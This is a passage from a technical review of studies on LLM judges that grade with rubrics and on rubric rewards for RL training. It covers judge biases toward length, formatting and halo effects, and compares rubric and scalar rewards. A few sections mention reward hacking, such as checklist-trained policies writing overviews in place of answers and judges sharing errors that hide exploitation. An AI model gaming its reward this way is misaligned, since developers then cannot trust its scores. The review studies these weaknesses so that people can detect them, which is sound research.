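| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined, with equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined, with weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The rubrics in the second row lowered accuracy by about 12 points on both tests, and on JudgeBench the judge scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may partly explain this, because broad criteria often give both answers the same total. Sample answers helped a great deal on JudgeBench, but on human preferences the judge still did better without a rubric than with a rubric that used them.

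The refined rubrics came from a method called recursive rubric decomposition. A model first proposes criteria after reading eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. The method discards criteria that largely repeat others, as well as criteria that favor an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. Finally, it adjusts the weights to avoid counting nearly the same thing several times, though most of the gain was present even with equal weights.

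Moving from no rubric to a refined rubric changes what the judge checks, how the judgment is split into criteria and how the results are combined, all at once. Comparing the rubrics with each other is more informative, because the judge applies separate criteria in each case, yet accuracy on JudgeBench ranges from 43% to 73%. The filter that uses the weak model may let through criteria that reward GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o's answers probably differ from Llama's in style as well as quality.

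*RubricBench* better isolates the effect of the criteria's source. Zhang and colleagues kept the judge and its settings the same and gave it no rubric, a rubric it wrote itself, or a rubric that human experts wrote from the instruction without seeing the answers. The accuracy gain of about 27 points from human rubrics, mentioned earlier, comes from this comparison.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
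|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

In one of the questions, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human rubric directs the judge to the real problem by requiring the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric has the judge check the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total, rather than one that asks for the rate.

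Adding more model-written criteria did not close the gap. Sampling 32 rubrics instead of 4 slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 75.4% with two human-written criteria to 85.3% with eight. These results fit the view that missing qualities are a bigger problem than too few separate verdicts. Judges still made errors with human rubrics, some because they prioritized the criteria differently than the experts intended.

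Asking a model to review a rubric can make the rubric worse. Asgari and colleagues had Opus review the hand-written security checks four times for gaps and ambiguity. In two runs, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% and 11%, mainly because Opus kept adding requirements that reports advise on how to fix the problems. In another experiment, the reviewing model also wrote its own test reports. The judge gave the verdict the model intended on at least 71 of 72 tests, but the rubric failed 94% of the reports that were actually correct. The tests missed this error because the model had written them to the same mistaken standard as the rubric.

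*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar limit. An editing model, using no human labels, clarified the parts of a rubric on which a panel of judges disagreed. The judges then agreed more often with each other, but no more often with people.

### What a reference answer adds

Exam rubrics often come with an official answer, which may affect grading more than the criteria do. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort each. The same six configurations then graded the answers. For 12 of the questions, they graded first with the full rubric, then without the criteria, and finally without the criteria or the official answer.

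Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it dropped to 0.628, and the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges still separated good answers from weak ones on a math question they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank by about two-thirds.

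So the criteria added almost nothing once the judge had the answer. This complicates the case for rubrics in training, where a rubric can pass along a reference answer. Some of the benefit that Gunjal and colleagues' judges got from rubrics may have come from facts in the reference answers behind the rubrics rather than from the list format.

Lin's results are least informative about tasks with no official answer, where developers most need rubrics. The judges gave the six writers' essays nearly the same marks as one another, both with a 26-level rubric and with no guidance. Without human markers, Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges had failed to distinguish them. For the same reason, the reliability figures show that the judges agreed with each other, but not that they were right.

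### Length and formatting, with and without a rubric

Rubrics improve accuracy in some of these experiments, but a judge can become more accurate without becoming less sensitive to length or formatting. *RubricBench* comes close to testing whether rubrics reduce this sensitivity, because it includes pairs in which the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about 40% without a rubric, which is worse than guessing and suggests that such features misled them. But the totals in the table also cover pairs with complicated instructions or faulty reasoning, so they don't show how much the human rubrics helped on the pairs with misleading length or formatting.

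*CDRRM* (2026) claims that its rubrics reduce judges' bias toward long answers. The system compares two answers and writes a short rubric for that pair. On RM-Bench, an ordinary Qwen3-8B model using these rubrics scored 90.4% on Easy pairs and 81.1% on Hard pairs, where style favors the worse answer. No scalar reward model in the comparison scored above 54.3% on the Hard pairs.

A fairer comparison uses the same judge with and without rubrics, though the researchers report only overall RM-Bench accuracy for it. The judge scored 74.7% with no rubric, 75.0% with rubrics from a generator that skipped the detailed comparison of the two answers, and 86.1% with the full method. Merely having a rubric therefore made almost no difference on RM-Bench. A judge can also resist much of the influence of style without a rubric. BR-RM-Qwen-8B, a judge of similar size that writes out its reasoning but that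 the researchers don't class as rubric-based, scored 76.1% on the Hard pairs.

The system also has the advantage of seeing both answers before it writes the criteria. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary and gets one answer that is a complete paragraph and another that is long, heavily formatted and cut off in mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge, Qwen3-8B, chose the longer answer. It chose the paragraph after the system wrote a rubric that required the summary to be complete and ruled out headers and bullet points that the user hadn't requested. The criteria identified real faults because the system could see them in the answer. In rubric training, the criteria are usually fixed for each prompt before the policy writes its answers, so the rubric's author would have to anticipate the faults.

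Lin reports that judges using a rubric showed no preference for length. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and their average scores were almost equal, at 87.5% and 86.8% of full marks. Lin concludes that the judges were rewarding coverage of the criteria, and that longer answers to a question usually covered more of them. This is reasonable, but the two models' answers also differed in content, so a small bonus for length could have hidden a slight weakness in Claude's. The length analysis also has no comparison without a rubric, so it can't show that the rubric removed a bias.

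Essay-scoring results also leave it unclear whether scoring aspects of writing separately makes a judge rely less on length. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B's scores under a holistic rubric had a correlation of 0.47 with essay length, compared with 0.71 for human scores. On ELLIPSE, a dataset with separate scores for different aspects of writing, the model's correlation was 0.33. The rubric may not explain the lower correlation, because the two datasets contain different essays. Longer essays may also be better, so a correlation with length doesn't necessarily show bias.

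A more direct test gives the judge two versions of the same answer that differ only in length or formatting, first without a rubric and then with one. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik (2026) built such pairs in *Judging the Judges* to compare nine ways of prompting judges or combining their verdicts. One method used a bare prompt, and another added a rubric with scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. In the length pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In the style pairs, one answer used Markdown and the other had the same content in plain prose.

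With the bare prompt, the judges showed the biases below. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other.

| Judge, with no rubric | Toward the longer answer | Toward Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
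| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did, and it swayed them more than it did people. On 30 of the style pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time.

Soumik's largest gains came from combining a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and a second call with the answers in reverse order. This method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot comparisons, by 11.5 points. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised it by 7.3 points, so much of the gain may not come from the rubric. These figures measure agreement with people, which can improve while a bias toward Markdown remains.

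In the versions with a rubric, the judge gave an overall verdict instead of adding up its scores on the criteria. The design therefore tests whether working through a rubric changes that verdict. It can't show whether a reward calculated from verdicts on individual criteria would depend less on length or formatting, and none of the other studies above reports that comparison on matched edits.

A judge may miss verbosity even when asked about length directly. In one *Autorubric* (2026) test that scored each criterion separately, the judge identified 70% of brevity cases but only 14% of verbosity cases.

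## Judging experiments: biases that remain when the judge has a rubric

Judges commonly make errors even when the rubric lists the right qualities. In an extreme case, a judge with a length criterion caught only one verbose answer in seven. A judge can give some qualities too much weight, let one verdict influence another, overlook a fault, or respond to how the rubric is worded. Fixing one of these errors may not reduce the others.

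### Criteria that count for more than the rubric says

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (*Style Outweighs Substance*, 2024) tried to measure how much each criterion counts when a judge gives one overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. They changed the prompt so that the judge also stated which answer it preferred on each of five criteria, but they didn't tell it how to prioritize the criteria. They measured how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. The figures below are averages for four judges, the newest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

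| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A model's style score was almost perfectly correlated with its overall score. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges reweight the criteria they are given, but the causation could also run the other way. The judge gave all its preferences in response to one prompt, so it may have chosen the better answer first and then credited that answer with better style.

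In their second experiment, they changed the answers instead. They added one kind of fault at a time to all the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge the results. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, and compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. This small penalty could mean that the judge gave little weight to errors, or that it failed to detect them, since a changed fact may affect only one sentence while sarcasm affects every sentence.

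### Picking a winner when the criteria conflict

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tell the judge which answer wins on each criterion, so missed errors cannot explain its verdicts. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, uses simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. Its five yes-or-no criteria are correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 1,345 of its 4,200 pairs, each answer is better on at least one criterion. Under the instructions, the judge may name a winner only if that answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. It may not invent weights or decide by the number of criteria won.

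Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the conflicting pairs, they named a winner anyway, from 9% of the time for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer both times, and it was always the one that won on more criteria, even though the instructions had ruled out choosing that way. Other choices depended on position. On 766 of the pairs, GLM-4-9B chose the same position in both orders.

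These results complicate the idea that judges apply fixed hidden weights. Once the judges could no longer read the answers, their consistent choices fitted equal weights on the criteria. But TradeoffBench has no criterion for tone, so it doesn't directly test the bias toward style that Feuer and colleagues reported.

A judge that counts criteria can also contradict the rubric's weights. The two warfarin answers have equal weighted scores, but such a judge would choose B because it meets two of the desired criteria and A meets one.

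Reasoning almost eliminated these errors, and three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But even with reasoning, a judge can't find a priority in a rubric that doesn't contain one. When GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves and the rubric had no rule for conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments on conflicting pairs, and in 119 of those it didn't state which priority it had used. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner on these pairs.

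A judge can reasonably name a winner without a rule for ranking the criteria. Someone who asks which answer is better usually wants a choice, and most people would put correctness ahead of concision. But a developer who sees only the verdict can't check which criterion the judge put first.

The explicit rule worked less well on ordinary answers. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, on which all four raters agreed that the criteria of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and three smaller Qwen models did so in 54–86% of theirs. Every winner followed from the judge's own scores, which showed no conflict, so the judges applied the rule correctly but missed a disadvantage that all four raters had seen. A good impression of one answer may have raised its scores on every criterion,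 although the researchers didn't test for this.

### One impression, several scores

The halo effect occurs when a judge's overall impression of an answer, or the answer's score on one criterion, biases the scores on other criteria. For example, a fluent answer might get credit for accuracy it doesn't have. The effect is hard to measure because good answers are often good in several ways, so correlated scores may be accurate.

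In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models use five criteria to score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national exam. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting the scores, and fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the criterion's difficulty. If a judge's scores on different criteria still rise and fall together after the statistical model removes these influences, the judge may be showing a halo effect.

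The remaining correlation averaged 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for the registered plan's comparison group, trained human raters who had scored English school essays. The gap of 0.116 narrowly exceeded the preset threshold of 0.10, which suggested that the judges showed more halo than people.

But the comparison involved different essays, criteria and languages. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, then fitted one model to both sets of scores, which reversed the result.

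| English essays | Median judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

When Sunkavalli fitted the model to the human raters' scores alone, their figures were 0.00–0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8. Adding the judges' scores raised the human figures by about 0.3 or more, even though the human scores had not changed, so the measure depends heavily on whose scores go into the model. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and acknowledges that the second comparison was unplanned and might not have happened if the first had found no difference. The audit gives no good reason to think that judges show more halo than trained people.

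### One call per criterion

The usual remedy is to call the judge separately for each criterion, so that it can't see its other verdicts. *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric judging, does this by default. Sunkavalli tried it with six inexpensive judges, in an experiment outside the registered plan. The median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Some halo may remain because the judge still reads the whole essay each time, and the essay's style can affect every verdict.

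A smaller halo effect doesn't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested accuracy on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion. Three inexpensive models read either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric, and in both cases gave a separate verdict on each criterion. The test therefore isolates the effect of reading the criteria together.

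| Judge | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric | Verdicts that differed between methods | Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric run was repeated | Extra cost of separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | 24.3% | 13.8% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | 11.6% | 7.4% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | 22.6% | 12.1% | 23% |

The method changed more verdicts than repeating the same request did, and it changed many, but it had little effect on overall accuracy. Each judge was also tested with both methods on nine sets of answers, and only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference. Reading the whole rubric raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy on learners' essays by about 6 points. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers that people rated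 on several attributes. The tests of the two methods ran eight days apart, so changes to the models could explain some of these differences.

Dev and colleagues, whose tests appear in the previous section, also found that splitting a rubric into separate calls helped in some cases and hurt in others. Together, the two studies suggest that separate calls do not reliably make judges more accurate.

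Measuring accuracy against human labels may also understate the benefit. In HelpSteer2, the correctness rating correlates at 0.94 with overall helpfulness, so raters may have let their general impression of a response affect its correctness score (a halo effect). If so, a judge that avoided this effect by assessing correctness independently would disagree with the labels more often, and its measured accuracy wouldn't reflect the improvement.

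### Errors that judges share

A second judge may not catch the first judge's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a classifier-like judge from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. They took the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of answers. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 95% of Jev's errors.

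This weakens the case for using a second model as the reference judge in a training experiment, because if both judges make the same mistake, the gap between their scores will understate reward hacking. The median verdict of the three models didn't clearly beat the best single judge on any of the nine sets.

The judges may also have been right in some of these cases. One criterion was whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact, but the dataset supplied no fact for 18 replies. Human raters marked the criterion as met for all 18, while each language-model judge marked it as not met for 12 or 13. In another set, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges rated it lower. In both cases the judges followed the written criterion more closely than the human raters did.

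Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that raters often rely on conventions that the criteria don't state. For example, experienced raters of learners' essays know how many grammatical errors are normal for that group. A judge given only the phrase "some errors in grammar" doesn't have that information, and the three language models scored these essays much lower than the raters did. The researchers caution that they inferred these conventions after seeing the models' errors and did not test them by changing the wording of the criteria.

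### Why judges may miss verbosity

The *Autorubric* result on verbosity, mentioned earlier, comes from 100 short chatbot conversations that its developers generated along with the reference labels. Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of each response and was right 81% of the time, but it identified only 14% of the verbose responses. Because it made only 19 errors in total, at most 22 responses can have been verbose. The 14% figure therefore comes from a small sample and a single judge.

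Rao and Callison-Burch found what looks like the opposite on HelpSteer2, where the judges agreed with people more closely about verbosity than about any other attribute. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, the judges scored 0.58–0.69 for verbosity and at most 0.33 for correctness, coherence and complexity.

HelpSteer2's verbosity scale runs from minimal to extensive detail, and a judge does well if it puts answers in roughly the right order. In the *Autorubric* test, the judge also has to decide when detail becomes excessive. A judge could correctly rank answers by length and still rarely call one too long. If so, a developer who wants to discourage padding might do better to ask the judge how much detail an answer contains and set the limit separately, although neither study tests this.

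The *Autorubric* judge was also lenient, with overall scores that averaged 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of responses was still close to the reference, with a correlation of 0.81. Its ratings on the four graded criteria matched the reference exactly only 38–58% of the time, but were within one step 85–93% of the time.

### Strictness and the direction of the scale

Judges can also apply the same rubric with different strictness. In Sunkavalli's audit, which used Brazilian essays graded on a 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below it. All 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, so a developer who compared only correlations would have missed the difference.

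The wording of the rubric affected how the judges ranked by strictness. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, about 12 of the 55 pairs of judges switched order. Paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric switched only about 3 pairs.

A constant difference in strictness has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of answers to the same prompt, but it matters if the developer changes judges during a project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a reward curve that spanned the update would show a false drop in quality.

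Even the choice of numbers can change a score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed rating scales so that, for example, 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5. They kept the descriptions of quality the same and converted the reversed scores back before comparing them. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, they also ran the normal scale twice:

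effect of reversal = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

On SummEval, a set of news summaries, the effect varied widely between judges.

| Judge | Agreement, normal scale twice | Agreement, normal and reversed | Effect of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

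Reversal had an effect of more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. Gemma and GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement after reversal, but reversal itself affected GPT-5.4 much less, because most of its disagreement also appeared when nothing was changed. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models was affected more than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks.

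Reversing the scale would not affect a judge that relied only on the descriptions. But the results don't show that scores on the normal scale are wrong, because judges have probably seen far more scales on which higher is better. Kim and colleagues recommend calling the judge twice, once with each direction of the scale, and averaging the scores. They report that this makes scores less dependent on the scale's direction without reducing agreement with people. A rubric with only yes-or-no criteria has no numerical scale to reverse.

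### When the criterion predicts the verdict

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that a criterion's text can partly predict the judge's verdict. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge answers to medical questions using criteria that doctors had written for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion alone, without the question or the answer, and it did better than chance.

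This could happen even with a perfect judge, because a classifier can learn that some criteria are met more often than others. For example, few answers meet a criterion that requires an exact starting dose of a drug, while many meet one that requires a suggestion to see a doctor.

The researchers therefore ran two more tests. In the first, another model wrote two answers to the same question, one meant to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the answer stayed the same and the model rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite. The judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama.

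These are poor results, but they come from a single judge with 7 billion parameters, released in 2024. A similarly small model wrote the test answers and the reversed criteria, and some of them may have been faulty despite the researchers' checks. Much newer judges responded closely to the content of criteria in the security-report experiments by Asgari and colleagues. The counterfactual tests are therefore more useful for checking a particular judge than for drawing conclusions about judges in general.

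### What separate verdicts reveal and what they fix

When a formula combines separate verdicts, the judge can't reweight the criteria in the final step, but the individual verdicts may still be wrong.

| Error | What stored verdicts reveal | Do separate verdicts and a formula fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights or unstated priorities | A mismatch between the criterion verdicts and an overall verdict | Yes, though the developer's weights may be wrong |
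| Halo | Correlated verdicts, which may also reflect real quality | No, though separate calls may reduce it |
| Missed verbosity or factual errors | Nothing, unless someone checks the answers | No |
| Strictness | A consistent gap from human scores, if those exist | No, though GRPO cancels a constant gap |
| Errors shared between judges | Nothing, because the judges agree | No |

The weights in a rubric can be checked against people's choices. Pan and colleagues checked them using HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared conversations on four criteria and also picked an overall winner. Their strict rule, which names a winner only when the criteria don't conflict, decided 78% of about 30,000 comparisons. A second rule let each criterion carry between 20% and 40% of the weight and named a winner only if every such weighting agreed. It decided another 756 comparisons. Those extra decisions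 disagreed with the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the strict rule.

The source of the criterion scores made a much larger difference on MultiPref. The strict rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of the other three raters. Neither test involved a language model. A rubric can therefore combine its verdicts correctly and still give the wrong result for a particular user.

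## Training with rubrics instead of scalar scores: the reported gains

A judge with these flaws might still train a better policy than a scalar reward model, which has its own flaws. Researchers test this by training copies of one starting model on different rewards and comparing the resulting policies. Most of these experiments measure benchmark scores, which don't measure reward hacking directly, so one reward can produce a larger improvement than another even if both are being exploited by the policies trained on them.

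### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each of 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. For a translation request, one requirement is that the text is in Spanish. To produce each checklist, they had four small models answer the instruction, with varying success. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read the answers, listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each requirement a weight from 0 to 100.

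The same 72-billion-parameter model graded each answer from 0 to 100 on each requirement, and the researchers averaged 25 grades to reduce noise. Where a program could check the requirement, they averaged the program's result with the model's grade. The final score was a weighted average over the requirements.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated two answers to each instruction. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement, labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained the policy with DPO. They also trained copies of the policy on labels from other graders, including two scalar reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM. One of the other graders was the same 72B judge without a checklist, again with 25 grades per answer.

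| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | 72B judge, no checklist | 72B judge, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The top three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific constraints, and the other two compare its answers with GPT-4's on ordinary requests. Only the checklists improved the policy on all five. But Skywork did slightly better than the checklists on Arena-Hard and far better on AlpacaEval, so the results support the paper's title for following constraints but not for general conversation.

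InFoBench and FollowBench also score an answer by how many listed requirements it meets, so they resemble the reward used to train the checklist policy. IFEval is more independent of that reward because programs check its constraints. The gain on IFEval was only 1.3 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues report that IFEval scores varied moderately among the models they trained.

Comparison with the judge without a checklist better isolates the effect of the rubric. Adding the checklist raised scores on every benchmark, by 3.4 to 8 points. Part of the gain came from the checking programs, but without them the policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points more than with the judge without a checklist. The checklist version also used more computation, because the judge gave 25 grades for each requirement instead of 25 for the whole answer.

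The method used to generate the checklists also mattered. When the larger model wrote them from the instruction alone, the trained policy scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below its starting point, and 72.8 on FollowBench. Rubrics written from the prompt alone also did badly in the judging experiments described earlier.

The checklist grader was less accurate than Skywork on RewardBench, both on difficult chat questions (80.7% vs. 89.9%) and on safety (71.4% vs. 93.0%), yet the policy trained with it followed constraints better. This is more evidence that accuracy on a fixed test is a limited guide to how well a reward trains a policy.

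In early runs, policies trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers suspected reward hacking, so they added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone. This kind of repair follows from the omitted-qualities account, since the original checklists had left out something that probably seemed too obvious to write down.

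### The same judge with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues also kept the judge the same and tested whether separate verdicts help. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, once on about 20,000 medical prompts and once on about 20,000 science prompts. They tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and the science policies on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

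| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Four generic criteria for every prompt | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Explicit aggregation, o3-mini's rubrics | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Explicit aggregation, GPT-4o's rubrics | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Implicit aggregation, o3-mini's rubrics | 31.1% | 38.6% |
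| Implicit aggregation, GPT-4o's rubrics | 31.9% | 36.6% |

On HealthBench, the best rubric policy scored 28% higher, in relative terms, than the policy trained on a plain rating. Implicit aggregation, which uses a single rating, beat explicit aggregation on both benchmarks with both sets of rubrics. So the benefit came from showing the judge the criteria, and asking for separate verdicts did not add to it. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' view that breaking quality into criteria is what makes it checkable in fields with no automatic test.

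Explicit aggregation used fixed weights as well as separate verdicts, so the result doesn't prove that separate verdicts are harmful. For every prompt, an essential criterion counted 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. The researchers suggest that a judge can balance the criteria better for each prompt. The benchmarks also don't show which reward a policy would exploit sooner in a longer run.

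Much of the gain probably came from the reference answers that the rubrics were based on. A policy trained with a judge that was given the reference answer but no rubric scored 31.6% on HealthBench, almost the same as the best rubric policy. Lin similarly found that criteria added almost nothing in exam grading once the judge had the official answer. In another experiment, which used HealthBench's own prompts as training data, a policy trained with o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9% when o3-mini had been given reference answers and 32.4% when it had not.

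The advantage over a plain rating also depended on the judge. In a test of four judges, implicit aggregation improved the policy's score by 4.7 points with Qwen-7B, 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 with Qwen-32B and 0.1 with Qwen-14B. The GPQA differences are less certain because accuracy varied by up to 5 points between repeated tests of the same policy.

HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, though doctors wrote its criteria. A policy that learned to cover many points by training on model-written medical rubrics could do well on it partly because the format is similar. None of the paper's baselines is a scalar reward model trained on preferences.

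### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, include such a baseline. They begin with a theory of which grading errors do the most damage. Suppose the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the proxy changes the order of the answers without changing the overall spread of scores. Let q(u) be the true quality of the answer with proxy score u. Under the training objective described earlier, the best possible policy has:

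average quality = weighted average of q(u) for u from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to exp(u/β)

The distance from the starting model depends only on β, so proxies that make different errors can be compared at equal distance. With β = 0.1, the top 10% of answers by proxy score get 63% of the probability after training, and the bottom half get less than 1%.

Training on a perfect proxy reward would produce a policy that beats the starting model 90% of the time. Reversing the proxy's ranking of the best 40% of answers lowers that rate to 69%, while reversing its ranking of the worst 40% leaves the rate at about 90%, because training makes those answers rare. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward has to distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones.

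However, the theory assumes that the proxy score depends only on an answer's true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. It therefore leaves out errors caused by surface cues, such as a reward model favoring the longer of two equally good answers. The theory shows where errors are harmful, but not whether rubrics are less prone than preference scores to errors of this kind.

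Excellent answers are also rare in the starting model's output, so developers usually have to get them from stronger models. A scalar reward model trained on those answers might learn the stronger models' style. The researchers argue that a rubric avoids this because it lists only relevant qualities. But two excellent answers often meet all the same criteria and tie.

### Refining a rubric with excellent answers

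To break these ties, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric from the prompt, scored a pool of answers with it, and showed GPT-4.1 the top two. The model then added or rewrote criteria to capture the difference. Repeating the process moves the comparison toward better answers. Recursive rubric decomposition, described earlier, is also a way to find criteria that separate answers the current rubric does not.

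In one medical example, two answers both correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. Only one mentioned urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Under a refined rubric that included this point, that answer scored 25 out of 27 and the other scored 22.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini checking the criteria. GPT-4.1 then compared the policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. For the scalar baseline, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model, using pairs that GPT-4.1 had labeled.

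| Reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, pairs from the starting model | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Scalar, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Scalar, both kinds of pairs | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Rubric, from the prompt only | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric, refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Rubric, refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6% |
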